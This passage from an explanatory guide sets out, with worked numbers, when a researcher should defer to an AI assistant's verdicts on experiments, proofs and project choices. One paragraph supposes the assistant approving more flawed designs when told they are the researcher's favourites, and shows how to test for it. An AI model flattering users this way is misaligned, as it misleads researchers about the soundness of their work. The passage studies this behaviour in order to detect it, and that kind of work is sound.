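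| Does the experiment test the hypothesis? | Use as one opinion | The models tested so far approved too many unsound designs, but she can check the assistant's objections. |
| Is the project worth three months? | Use as one opinion | Nobody has shown that assistants choose projects well, or that researchers working alone do. A one-week trial limits the cost of a mistake. |
| Is lying a gap between internal state and output? | Judge first and consult afterwards | Nobody can yet compile a record on such questions, and the answer will shape the rest of her work. |

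For the proof, she defers to the assistant only on whether the steps are valid, and she still has to compare the theorem's assumptions with how she collected her conversations. Once she has written down her own definition of lying, the assistant can be very helpful, for instance by finding cases that her definition gets wrong.

The verdict on the experiment could change within a few weeks. Suppose the researcher's colleagues have 60 old, unpublished designs, of which 30 held up and 30 turned out to have a serious flaw. She and the assistant judge all of them without knowing which is which. She is right about 42 and the assistant about 54. The assistant approves 27 of the sound designs and 3 of the flawed ones.

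In the published tests, an approval from the average model raised the chance that a design was sound only from 50 to 55 percent. Her assistant now approves 27 of 30 sound designs and 3 of 30 flawed ones, a likelihood ratio of 9, so its approval raises the chance from 50 to 90 percent. These samples are small, and the assistant's true accuracy on either kind of design could be as low as 73 percent. Even if it were that low on both, an approval would still raise the chance to about 73 percent. She could reasonably move to deferring with checks, which here means accepting an approval after testing the most plausible rival explanation herself.

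She should also test whether the assistant is as strict when her prompt reveals which answer she wants. Suppose she submits the 30 flawed designs again, this time describing them as her own favourite ideas, and it approves 12 of them. If it still approves 27 of the sound ones, the likelihood ratio falls to 27/12, and an approval raises the chance that a design is sound only to 69 percent. She should either go back to treating its verdict as one opinion or stop telling it whose design it is judging.

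### What deference can cost a field

Deference that is reasonable for each researcher can leave a field with fewer independent judgments. Suppose 15 researchers are each right about 70 percent of experimental designs, their errors are independent, and they all use an assistant that is right about 80 percent. Each does better by deferring. But a majority vote of the 15 would be right 95 percent of the time if they judged for themselves, and only 80 percent of the time if they all repeated the assistant's answer. Using different assistants would help only partly, since they share some of their mistakes. The researchers can keep most of the benefit of both approaches by writing down their own verdicts before asking the assistant, then acting on its answer in their own work and pooling their first verdicts when the field has to decide something important.

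### Keeping a judgment too long

Keeping a judgment also has a downside when the assistant would make it better. Suppose the researcher reads 200 scripts a year and is wrong about 20 of them, while the assistant would be wrong about 4. If she insists on her own verdict every time, she makes 16 more mistakes a year than the assistant would and loses hours she could have spent designing her experiments. The physicists whose answer keys turned out to contain errors would also have been wrong to overrule the agent that disagreed with them.

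Clymer's standard is useful here because it compares the assistant with what people would conclude without it, rather than with perfection. A lack of evidence that the assistant chooses projects well isn't evidence that the researcher does. She may have spent months on the idea and badly want it to succeed. If neither has a track record of choosing projects well, both opinions are weak evidence, and a quick experiment may be more informative than either.

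One good reason to keep some judgments is to stay in practice, since a researcher who never reads proofs will eventually be unable to check one. She doesn't need to read every proof to keep the skill, and the random tenth of answers she already checks for her record may well be enough.

A researcher can check whether she is holding on to a judgment for too long by recording each time she overrules the assistant and who turned out to be right. Suppose she learns the outcome in 20 cases and the assistant was right in 15. If they were equally good judges of those cases, the assistant would be right in 15 or more only about 2 percent of the time. She should stop overruling it on that kind of question unless she has evidence the assistant doesn't have.
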